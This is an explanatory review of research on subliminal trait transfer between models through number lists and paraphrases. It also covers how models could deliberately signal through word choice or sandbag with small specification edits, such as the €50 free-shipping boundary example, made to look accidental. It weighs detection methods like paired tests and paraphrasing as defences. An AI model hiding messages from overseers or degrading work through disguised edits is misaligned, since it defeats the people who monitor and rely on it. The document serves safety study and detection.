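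A model may explain a word it chose in much the same way as one that someone planted. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers used random sampling to make a choice and put it in the model's history. The model's later explanations matched whichever choice was there. When the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason, the model gave the supplied reason. The model may therefore have invented its explanation for "scarf" in the same way it explains words it chose, and a sensible explanation for "large" could be just as unrelated to why the model wrote it.

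### When overlooking a change is reasonable

The results differ partly because the studies changed the text in different ways. A sentence about the rainforest is much easier to spot in a maths problem than a paraphrased step. Detection also depends on what the model is told or asked. Warning Opus 4.5 about prefills raised its detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points, and most models did not mention a change unless asked. Models also differ on the same test. Under Wang and colleagues' standard question, the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash detected some insertions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none. Cetoli's results and those of Napa and colleagues may therefore not hold for the strongest current models.

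A model's failure to notice a faithful paraphrase is weak evidence that it doesn't understand its own words. If someone changes "large" to "big" in the committee's sentence, the new word is one the model would have written itself about once in 32 attempts, by the invented figures used earlier. Seeing "big" therefore hardly proves tampering, whereas seeing "scarf" in the same place would. Even a model that remembered its probabilities perfectly would miss many small changes or raise many false alarms.

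Failing to notice a changed word is more serious when the new word changes the meaning, as when "will" replaces "may". To test whether models notice changes in meaning, researchers could replace a word with one of two alternatives to which the model gave equal probability, only one of which kept the meaning. If the model reacted more strongly to the one that changed the meaning, the difference couldn't be because that word was less likely. None of these studies made that comparison.

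Flagging more changes isn't always better. After the warning, Opus 4.5 moved away from its unaltered earlier answer in 12% of cases, up from 1%. The Claude models also disowned text more often when it had been rephrased, even though its arguments were unchanged. This sensitivity helps identify who wrote a text, but a model that reacts to every unfamiliar phrase isn't distinguishing the words that carry meaning from those that don't.

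## What wording can pass on without changing what a text says

If "large" and "big" both suit the committee's sentence, a model's choice between them can depend on something unrelated to the grant, such as chance or a preference that slightly affects everything the model writes. Wording can therefore carry information about the writer that isn't part of the message. The amount depends on how many equivalent wordings there are and how likely each one is.

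### How much room wording leaves

Entropy measures this amount in bits. A choice among four equally likely equivalents has an entropy of 2 bits. If there are only two and the writer picks one of them 90% of the time, the entropy is much lower:

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

"Large" was eight times as likely as "big" in the invented figures used earlier, so the choice between them carries about 0.5 bits of information. That is very little, but a long text contains many such choices.

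Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, estimated the amount for whole clauses. They used 20 stories that people had told aloud about events in their own lives, such as a brush with death. The probability of a clause is the probability of its meaning, given the story so far, times the probability of choosing that wording for it. Measured in bits, the two parts therefore add up:

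information in the clause = information in its meaning + information in its wording

The surprisal of Llama 3.1 70B gave the total, which averaged about 40 bits per clause. Language models don't assign probabilities to meanings, so Sivan and Tsodyks estimated the wording part and subtracted it. They had GPT-4 reword each story, then placed the new version before the original with a note that both told the same story in different words. The reworded version already supplied the meaning, so Llama's remaining surprisal should come from the wording. For a clause in which a boy with cramps starts yelling for help, surprisal fell from 25.2 bits to 14.0, which leaves 11.2 bits for the meaning. On average, meaning and wording accounted for about 20 bits each, and 20 bits is equivalent to a choice among about a million equally likely wordings.

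The even split is a rough estimate. Sivan and Tsodyks assume that each clause has a single meaning in context and that the reworded version has the same meaning or one close enough. A reworded story usually keeps some of the original words, and Llama can copy those, which makes the wording part look too small. Any nuance that GPT-4 dropped makes the wording part look too large. For a few clauses, the estimated amount of meaning was negative.

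Even an exact figure would be an upper limit on what wording can carry unnoticed, because near-synonyms also differ in tone. A writer who chooses "big" because it sounds friendlier is using some of those bits to convey meaning, even though the facts about the grant stay the same.

### How a model can learn a trait from unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that information of this kind can change a model trained on the text. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. They also found it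 with code and with chains of thought for maths problems, and misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment through numbers.

The trait did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offered a theory of why a shared starting point helps. If both models begin with identical weights, under suitable conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's had moved.

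*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail what happens when the teacher gets its preference from an instruction. The instruction "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a nearly constant direction, and training produces a similar shift in the student. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote, its numbers no longer passed on the preference. The shift affects both what a model says about cats and which numbers it writes, although the numbers have no meaningful connection to cats. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the shift's effect on the numbers, from which a student with the same internal quirks can learn the whole shift. A different model has different quirks, and when the researchers gave OLMo its own version of a trait's shift, it became worse at predicting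 the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

A test with random noise supports this explanation. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reasoned that if a teacher model that prefers cats wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, noise in its weights should weaken the link between the preference and the numbers. They added the same noise to the teacher and the student, and the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. The link therefore seems to depend largely on chance features of the weights that both models share.

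Later evidence suggests that a shared base model helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences while varying what teacher and student had in common. They counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models.

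| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

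In each row, far more students beat every control than chance would predict, but most of the effect disappears when the models differ. The models are also very small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student had become worse at language in general.

### Faithful paraphrases

A list of numbers has no meaning to preserve, so those experiments can't show whether a trait can pass through the wording of ordinary sentences. Gisler and colleagues tested this in March 2026. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, and had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes magnify objects. Teachers instructed to love a particular animal then paraphrased the sentences, as did a neutral teacher without that instruction. The researchers told all the teachers that they should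 preserve the original intent and that their own views were irrelevant.

GPT-4o-mini scored how faithful each paraphrase was from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded paraphrases containing words related to the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "fin" for dolphins, and even "sharp" and "heights" for eagles. Each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

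Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point gain for owls was not statistically significant.

The researchers repeated the experiment for dolphins and eagles with sentences hostile to the animal, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". The gains were about the same as before, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. When the neutral teacher paraphrased the hostile sentences, neither preference changed significantly, so mentioning the animals doesn't explain the gains. It also means the hostile sentences had hardly any effect of their own. The experiment therefore shows that the transfer can work through hostile content, but not that it could overcome text that made students dislike dolphins.

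The most important question is whether the paraphrases were faithful, and no person checked them systematically. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that the first judge had accepted. A few of the rejected paraphrases were plainly wrong. For example, one original sentence said that ecosystems would benefit from "reallocating dolphin budgets", and a dolphin-loving teacher changed this to redirecting funds towards dolphins. About 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases that the researchers checked had softened or reversed the hostile message in this way, which is probably too few to explain a gain of 18 points.

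Small shifts in tone are harder to rule out. In the unrelated sentences, the dolphin-loving teacher used "your" 21 times and "enjoy" eight times, while the neutral teacher used "your" twice and "enjoy" once. The eagle-loving teacher used "countless" 24 times and the neutral teacher used it once. Gisler and colleagues listed the words with the most lopsided counts, and the teachers paraphrased each sentence many times, so a single habit of phrasing could account for all the uses of a word. Still, "countless" is a little grander than "many". The paraphrases may have matched the originals as closely as the judges required but still differed from them in smaller ways.

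The study also covers only one small model and only preferences for animals. Blank and colleagues repeated the basic result with another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their teacher model, which had a preference for tigers, paraphrased a general set of instructions and answers, and the student model trained on the paraphrases acquired the same preference. Rewording alone therefore seems to pass on a preference in at least two models, though in both cases language models checked the text for leaks.

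### Which tokens carry the trait

Researchers have proposed two accounts of which part of the text carries the trait. Zur and colleagues propose that it is carried by entangled tokens, which are unrelated tokens whose probabilities rise together. A token's score is w_a · h, and a model has many more tokens than h has dimensions, so the weights of different tokens can't all point in independent directions. A hidden state that raises the score of "owl" may therefore also raise the score of "087". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) explains that, conversely, a prompt containing "087" can make a model favour owls.

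Schrodi and colleagues showed that entangled tokens can't be the whole explanation, because students still learned the trait when training left those tokens out. They pointed instead to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. At most points in a list of numbers, a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same digit, so the student can't learn from it which animal the teacher loves. When Schrodi and colleagues masked the divergence tokens, so that the student read them but didn't learn to predict them, most of the transfer disappeared.

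Unlike a forking token, a divergence token is informative because another teacher would have written something else there, even if the choice doesn't affect the rest of the text. In prose, a point where one teacher writes "large" and another writes "big" might be a divergence token, but Gisler and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether such tokens explain the transfer through paraphrases.

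The trait also doesn't depend on a fixed list of tokens. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) banned whichever character a teacher overused most in numbers, punctuation and other wordless formats. In 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, the teacher then began to overuse a different character.

Whether the choice of numbers matters more than their order depends on the model. In GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the numbers across a teacher's responses greatly reduced the transfer. Tang and colleagues drew every number independently, based only on how often the teacher had started a response with it. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. If prose works similarly, a teacher might pass on a trait through how often it uses certain words, where it uses them, or both.

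### How fragile the effect is

Students often fail to pick up a trait. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma students with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training small matrices that are added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how much they can express. For Qwen, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

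The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. When tested with the same system prompt, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. With an empty system prompt, that fell to 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training.

The title of the paper by Nief and colleagues calls subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, which now seems too strong. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three larger models when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did find it in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Details of the training evidently matter a great deal, because results conflict even within the Llama 3.1 family. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning there, while Hadley and Gultepe found that students named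 the teacher's animal almost every time. Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses, so it's unclear whether their result depends on similar details.

When a trait does pass, the student may learn only an approximate version of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much each of 30 related traits gained after training. In 75.3% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Amjith and colleagues found that students can pick up a teacher's topic without its attitude to that topic. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the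 original model.

Almost everything known about the mechanism comes from studies of number sequences, including the work on entangled and divergence tokens, the dependence on rank and instructions, the noise experiment and the comparisons between base models. Zhao and Zhong found similar groupings of traits with code and maths solutions. For prose with a fixed meaning, there is good evidence that a trait can pass between copies of the same model, but little evidence about which words carry it or how easily small changes in training would stop it. Other researchers have passed traits between different models through prose, but its content could vary, so the student may have learned from hints in what the text said.

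### Why a judge can approve every sentence

Subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher to intend anything or to know which words carry the trait. The teachers in the paraphrase experiment were told to leave their views out, and the preference passed to the students anyway. Blank and colleagues shifted teachers' activations in random directions that stood for no concept, and the students learned those shifts too. A shift slightly changes the probabilities of many tokens, and a student that learns to predict enough of those tokens ends up with a similar shift. So subliminal learning is no evidence that a model can tell which of its own word choices leave the meaning intact. Deliberate signalling would require much more, because the model would have to choose particular words to convey a particular message.

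Judges of equivalence make mistakes, but even one that made none could approve every sentence and miss the trait. Suppose that where "large" and "big" both fit, a neutral teacher writes "large" 50% of the time and a dolphin-loving teacher writes it 53% of the time (these figures are also invented). No single sentence would show which teacher wrote it. But over 10,000 such choices, the neutral teacher would usually write "large" between 4,900 and 5,100 times, and the dolphin-loving teacher would write it about 5,300 times. A judge that reads one pair of sentences at a time would miss this difference because it appears only in the collection as a whole.

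The amount of text affects what a student learns. In Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, students trained on between 1,000 and 40,000 examples from teachers that each preferred one of 16 animals. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's animal rose more than its preference for any other animal in only two of the 16 cases, and a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that favoured lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's animal gained the most in 14 cases. Adding new examples helped even when the total amount of training stayed the same, so repetition doesn't explain the improvement. A check on a small sample could therefore find no preference even when training on the full dataset would pass on a clear one.

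Reading more examples isn't enough to find the trait either. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to work out a teacher's instruction from the numbers it generated. In one method, GPT-5.4-mini read examples, proposed instructions, and saw how well each one predicted the data. It named the right animal in none of 20 runs. In another method, they used the teacher's own base model. They adjusted an artificial prompt, made of numbers instead of words, until it predicted the data as well as possible, then had the model put that prompt into words. This method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also recovered the trait from some datasets that had failed to change a student, so a text can contain information about a trait without passing it on to a student trained on that text.

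## What deliberate signalling or underperformance through small edits would require

A model would need several abilities at once to send a message deliberately through the choice between "large" and "big", or to sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) through edits too small to attract attention. Subliminal learning does not require this combination. The evidence for some of these abilities is much better than for others.

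### What a signal in the wording would need

For a deliberate signal to work, the text must have places where several wordings would pass as equivalent, and the model must recognise those places as it writes. It must then control which wording it uses without making the text worse. The reader must already know what each choice stands for.

Equivalent wordings are clearly available. Sivan and Tsodyks estimated 20 bits of freedom in wording per clause, and even if the true figure were far lower, a long text would have many places for small edits.

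There is less evidence that models recognise these places as they write, because researchers have tested how well models judge equivalence in finished text. A model also can't be sure that a choice will pass if it doesn't know how strictly someone will check the text.

The shared convention has the least evidence behind it. Unlike a student in subliminal learning, someone who reads the text but is not trained on it has to know in advance what choosing "big" over "large" means. Two copies of a model share many habits of wording, but a habit that doesn't vary with the message carries no information about it. The copies would still have to settle on a meaning for each choice, and none of the experiments on wording described so far had models do that.

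### Control over single words

Research on instruction following gives a fairly good picture of how well models control individual words. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) had 15 models write short texts under one to twelve instructions and checked each instruction with a simple program. The models complied 98% of the time when the only instruction was to include certain words, and equally often when it was to avoid one word. Across all prompts, including those with many instructions, they complied 80% of the time for required words and 90% for a forbidden word.

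Other kinds of control are much harder. The models avoided a given letter throughout a text only 47% of the time, even with no other instructions. When given eight instructions at once, they followed each one about 41% of the time on average, but all eight in only 5.7% of texts. Failures on different instructions were nearly independent, so even small risks of failure add up quickly. GPT-5.5, the best model, followed every instruction in at least half of its texts until it was given seven.

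Avoiding a word is hardest when it is the natural one to write. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models on *Taboo*, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. When those words weren't forbidden, only 24.7% of gpt-oss-20B's descriptions avoided them. Forbidding them raised this to 72.2% when the model didn't reason first. When it did reason, its only remaining mistakes were related forms of the forbidden words.

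Forbidding a word by name can also make a model more likely to use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The instruction had made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of the cases where the model used it anyway, and in 13% of the cases where the model complied.

Models also have some control over the text they write before an answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so.

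These results support the premise that a model can choose a particular word on request, at least when it has few other instructions. They are weaker evidence about signalling, because a required word can go anywhere it fits. Vasileva's program also checked whether the models followed the instructions, but not whether the text read naturally.

### Choosing a word at a stated frequency

A model can be good at including a word but poor at controlling how often it uses that word. Frequency matters because anyone with enough text can count words and would easily notice if a model suddenly wrote "big" much more often than usual.

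*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested whether eight models could answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the prompt asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. The same happened with words. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred "sun" to "moon" when asked to give each word half the time, but it never answered "sun" when the prompt listed "sun" first and asked for it 49% of the time.

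The models fail even though they understand the request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 runs. Asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

More randomness in the sampling wouldn't solve this. If the scores of A and B differ by g, then at temperature T

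P(A) / P(B) = e^(g/T)

On some of these tasks, g was more than 14. A ratio of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of T = 14 / ln(7/3), or about 17, but GPT-4o's interface allows at most 2.

Models newer than GPT-4o have the same difficulty. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, nine target probabilities from 1% to 99%. None reliably matched the targets unaided. Showing them their earlier choices didn't solve the problem, but giving them a random number generator greatly improved the results.

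Capable reasoning models can also do well without such a tool. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompt that tells a model to make up a random string and derive its choice from that string. This brings the model's choices close to the stated probabilities. The quality of the randomness depends on how much the model reasons, so this kind of control takes extra reasoning, which may be visible in the reasoning text.

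All these experiments asked for isolated answers rather than prose. A model that writes "large" a quarter of the time already varies its wording without trying. Most models seem unable to change that share deliberately to a chosen value. This makes it harder to signal without disturbing normal word frequencies, but it doesn't prevent a model from writing one particular word.

### One changed phrase in a specification

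For a model to sandbag through small edits, some edits must look trivial but make the result worse, the model must predict which ones will, and the drop in performance must look like an ordinary error. Unlike signalling, sandbagging doesn't require a reader who shares a convention with the model.

Suppose a shop asks a model to tidy up the specification for its website, and the model changes "Orders of at least €50 ship free" to "Orders of more than €50 ship free". The new line is as clear and readable as the old one, but an order of exactly €50 no longer ships free.

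A programmer who follows the new specification might test orders of €20, €49.99, €50.01 and €80. All four give the same result under both rules. Only an order of exactly €50 gives a different result, because it ships free under the original rule but not under the new one.

Random tests would probably miss this error. There are 10,000 possible amounts from €0.01 to €100.00, and the two rules give different results for only one of them. A thousand amounts drawn at random would have about a 10% chance of including it (1 − (9,999/10,000)^1,000). A tester who reads the original rule and checks the boundary needs only one test. Real customers may also find the error quickly, since prices and order totals are often round amounts.

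The edit looks trivial but changes the meaning, as replacing "may" with "will" did. A careful reader can therefore find it by comparing the two specifications, without knowing anything about the model that made it.

Bugs this small are easy to create in real programs. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) damaged 400 short Python programs, for example by changing a comparison such as "x < y" or shifting the end of a list. Changing a single token would repair 50.2% of them. But Zhu and colleagues kept only damaged programs that failed the existing tests, so their collection shows that tiny edits can break a program, but not how many tiny edits the tests would have missed.

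### Damage that nobody intended

A model could pass off deliberate damage to a document as accidental only where accidental damage is common. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how common it is in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They had 19 models make a change to a document and then undo it in a separate session. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files again. If it made no mistakes, the result would match the original.

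After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. These stronger models did most of their damage by making content incorrect, while weaker models mainly left things out. Incorrect content is harder to spot than a gap because, for example, a recipe still looks complete when 200 g of butter is changed to 800 g.

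Much of this damage didn't come from tiny edits. About 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10 percentage points, while many others were almost perfect. The tasks were also demanding, and the models had to handle irrelevant documents at the same time. The study is therefore better evidence that serious accidental damage is common than that it usually comes from a single changed word.

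*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) reports smaller errors from three commercial AI products given 170 editing tasks with spreadsheets, slides and documents. In one error, which closely resembles the shipping example, the revised rule counted a flight as delayed if it was 15 minutes late or more, but the edited file still described a flight exactly 15 minutes late as on time. In another file, the product changed a payment deadline correctly but dropped the condition that the invoice comply with the rules. A third file had the right average, but a fixed number had replaced the formula, so the average would not update when the data changed.

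These cases come partly from the notes of the person who ran the product, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are. On the 50 hardest tasks, no product created a file that met every requirement, but the automatic checks were strict and may have rejected some acceptable work.

Models also change code they should leave alone. One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks needed only a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same tests. In a sample of 100 large repairs that passed their tests, reviewers found unnecessary changes in 82.3% of those they could judge. Each unnecessary line is another place where a mistake could go unnoticed.

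A deliberate error in a ledger or a contract could easily pass as an accident. One in Python would stand out more, since 17 of the 19 models in Laban and colleagues' study preserved Python files almost perfectly. Developers can also reduce the number of accidental errors, which would make deliberate ones easier to find. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, unnecessary changes shrank by about a third and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

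### Foreseeing which edit does harm

Damage from an edit can be easy or hard to foresee, depending on how the edit causes it. In the shipping example, anyone who understands "at least" and "more than" can predict the effect. Models seem to have this kind of knowledge about code, since on average they repaired about 80% of the programs in which Zhu and colleagues had changed a comparison. However, the models didn't have to work out whether a program had a bug, and some may have fixed it by rewriting the surrounding code without finding the exact mistake.

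An edit can also cause harm by changing how a model responds to the text, which is much harder to foresee. When models tried to make the smallest change that would flip their own decisions, they usually failed, and even a comma can be a forking token.

Even in the easy case, the model may lack information about how the shop will test the program. The edit won't lower the program's score if the shop never tests an order of exactly €50, but the shop will find the error at once if it always tests boundaries. To lower the score in a way that looks accidental, a model would have to predict how thorough the checks are as well as understand the specification.

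### Why poor self-reports don't settle the question

Models are bad at reporting which of their words matter, but they might still be able to use those words deliberately, because a model's reports are a poor guide to what it can do. Probes of a model's activations identified important reasoning steps that a strong model couldn't identify from the text. Conversely, GPT-4o correctly described a distribution that it couldn't produce.

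Training can also create a behaviour without giving a model any insight into it. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 models before and after training to follow instructions. When asked to pick a number, all 15 chose less evenly after the training. The most common favourite between 1 and 100 was 42. Probably no developer intended to teach this habit.

Training can also give a model more useful control over its edits. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, to teach a model to make smaller repairs. On kinds of bugs that weren't in the training, it passed the tests 78.2% of the time with very few unnecessary changes. Training on examples of good repairs worked less well, because the model relied too heavily on the patterns it had seen. The same method could presumably reward worse edits, and the model wouldn't need to be able to explain them to succeed.

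Finally, a model that can't predict the effect of an edit could try several and see which one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, the share of prompts on which they followed every instruction rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, while the formula predicted 51 to 54. Extra attempts helped less than they would have if failures had been independent, because the models often repeated the same mistakes. A program also picked out the successful attempts, and without such feedback a model can't learn which of its edits worked.

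### What repeated and paired tests can reveal

All of these ways around poor self-knowledge change what the model writes, so researchers can look for them without asking the model anything. A habit created by training should recur across many tasks, and comparing the model with its version from before that training may reveal it. Trial and error leaves extra attempts in the records of the model's actions. If a model uses information in its activations that it doesn't report, its output should still change when that information changes.

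To test for signalling, researchers could have a model write the same text many times and count its word choices while varying something that shouldn't affect them. Smaller effects require more texts to detect. With 1,440 replies, Foster had about an 88% chance of detecting a word choice whose frequency differed from 50% by five percentage points. With 120 replies, the margin of error was about nine points.

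Averages alone can mislead. In one version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 chose the first option on the list in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had put each option first in half of the prompts, Gemma 4 chose each one exactly half of the time, the rate expected from random choice. Comparing pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the options revealed the pattern.

Choices can also be too regular. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers at once, each with a 15% chance of being "1", most models gave exactly one "1" in nearly every set. Independent choices would give exactly one in only about 35% of sets, and three or more in about 18%. A model that tries to look random may therefore get the average roughly right but vary too little from set to set.

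To test for sandbagging, researchers could give a model the same specifications in two situations, only one of which gives it a reason to do badly. Accidental errors should be about equally common in both. The comparison also needs a control in which the prompt is reworded without adding a reason to do badly.

Detecting small differences requires many tests. In a hypothetical case where a model makes a boundary error in 2% of specifications by accident and in 10% when it has a reason to, testing about 135 specifications in each situation would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate rose only from 2% to 3%, the same chance would require about 3,800 in each. A model could also behave well whenever it recognises a test, and then even many comparisons would not reveal a difference.

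Statistics are little help with a single document, because no one can tell from one boundary error whether a model made it on purpose. Either way, the shop can catch the error by comparing the new specification with the old one and testing an order of exactly €50.

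## Rewriting a model's output without changing its meaning

A shop can compare two versions of one specification line by line, but a developer with millions of lines of model-written text needs a less laborious method. One option is to rewrite all the text, usually with another model, in the hope of removing any hidden pattern in the wording while preserving the meaning.

### Four ways to control wording

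In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the text. It may change the words, the sentence structure and sometimes the order, but it must keep the claims and their strength the same.

A developer can standardise vocabulary with a list that gives one approved word for each group of near-synonyms. If "big" and "large" both become "large", the choice between them no longer carries any information. Everything not on the list stays the same, including any pattern in the sentence structure. A fixed list also ignores context, so a rule that turns "charge" into "cost" would change the meaning of a sentence about a criminal charge.

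A grammar-only edit corrects the mistakes in a text and keeps the author's vocabulary, order and tone, even where they are clumsy. A fluent model's output contains few mistakes, so such an edit barely changes it.

A watermark adds a pattern to a model's output. As the model writes, software uses a secret key to favour some words over others, so that anyone with the key can later recognise the text. This should affect only the choice between words that were already plausible under the model, and leave the meaning and quality unchanged.

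### Lost meaning and leftover patterns

A rewrite can fail by changing the meaning or by keeping the pattern it was supposed to remove. Light edits rarely change the meaning but leave most patterns in place. Replacing more words removes more patterns, but each replacement is another chance to change the meaning.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 sentences contain a telltale phrase. A judge compares each paraphrase with its original, and the developer restores the original wherever the judge rejects the paraphrase. A lenient judge rejects 75% of the bad paraphrases and 10% of the good ones, while a strict judge rejects 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones.

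| Method | Sentences with a changed meaning | Sentences that keep the telltale phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar-only edit | 10 | 170 |
| Paraphrase | 80 | 60 |
| Paraphrase with lenient judge | 20 | 81 |
| Paraphrase with strict judge | 8 | 109 |

Each time the judge rejects a paraphrase, the original sentence returns, sometimes with its telltale phrase, so a stricter judge protects the meaning but leaves more of the pattern in place. The severity of this trade-off depends largely on the judge. Even with the strict judge, paraphrasing here preserves more of the meaning and removes more of the pattern than the grammar-only edit does.

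A paraphrase can also introduce a new pattern, because the model that writes it has its own tendencies. In the dolphin experiment, it was the paraphrases that passed on the teacher's preference.

In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) tested how light and heavy editing affect the traces of a writer's native language. They used 450 essays by English learners with nine different native languages. They hid names, places and non-English words to reduce clues from the subject matter, then had GPT-4o guess each writer's native language from differently edited versions.

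| Version of the essay | Difference from the human corrections | Native language guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0% | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by people | none | 85.1% |
| Minimal corrections by a specialised system | 9.7% | 84.2% |
| Grammar correction by GPT-4o-mini | 26.3% | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 54.2% | 28.7% |

Correcting the writers' mistakes did little to hide where they came from. One Hindi speaker kept writing "As we know", which a grammar check leaves alone because it isn't an error. GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase reduced the use of that phrase, but it also changed learners' search for ways to learn English into a vaguer search for ways to "improve their skills". Even after paraphrasing, GPT-4o identified where the writers came from more often than the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among ten options.

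### What models did to 86 essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models' revisions of 86 student essays with the students' own. The essays, about self-driving cars, date from 2021, before ChatGPT's release. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five kinds of instruction: general revision, minimal edits, grammar correction, completion from the first paragraph, and expansion.

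The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Under the "minimal" instruction, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, so the essays became more formal and less personal.

In one grammar edit, Claude reversed a student's comparison of the pros and cons of self-driving cars. The student had argued that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America isn't ready for the cars. Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted "perhaps" and still concluded that America isn't ready, although that no longer follows.

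The result for minimal edits is weaker than it sounds, because the prompt, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," didn't ask for minimal edits. A model could reword every sentence and still follow the prompt. Claude's vocabulary even diverged more from the students' drafts under this prompt (0.57) than under the general one (0.48).

The grammar prompt was properly restrictive, but the models also received the expert's comments, which could include requests for better evidence or clearer claims. When Abdulhai and colleagues left the comments out, the grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini shifted the essays only about a third as far, on one measure of similarity, as they had with the comments. The reversed conclusion shows that a request for grammar corrections can seriously change an essay's meaning, but one selected example can't show how often this happens.

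### Does embedding distance measure meaning?

That measure of similarity uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. Abdulhai and colleagues treat the distance between two embeddings as the amount that meaning has changed. The students' revisions moved their essays' embeddings a short way in various directions. All three models moved the embeddings further, in a common direction, to a region where no student's essay had been.

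The models may have pushed every essay towards the same opinion or towards the same formal prose, and embeddings change with both. The researchers believe the models favoured self-driving cars, but for these essays they support this with examples rather than a count of how many essays changed sides.

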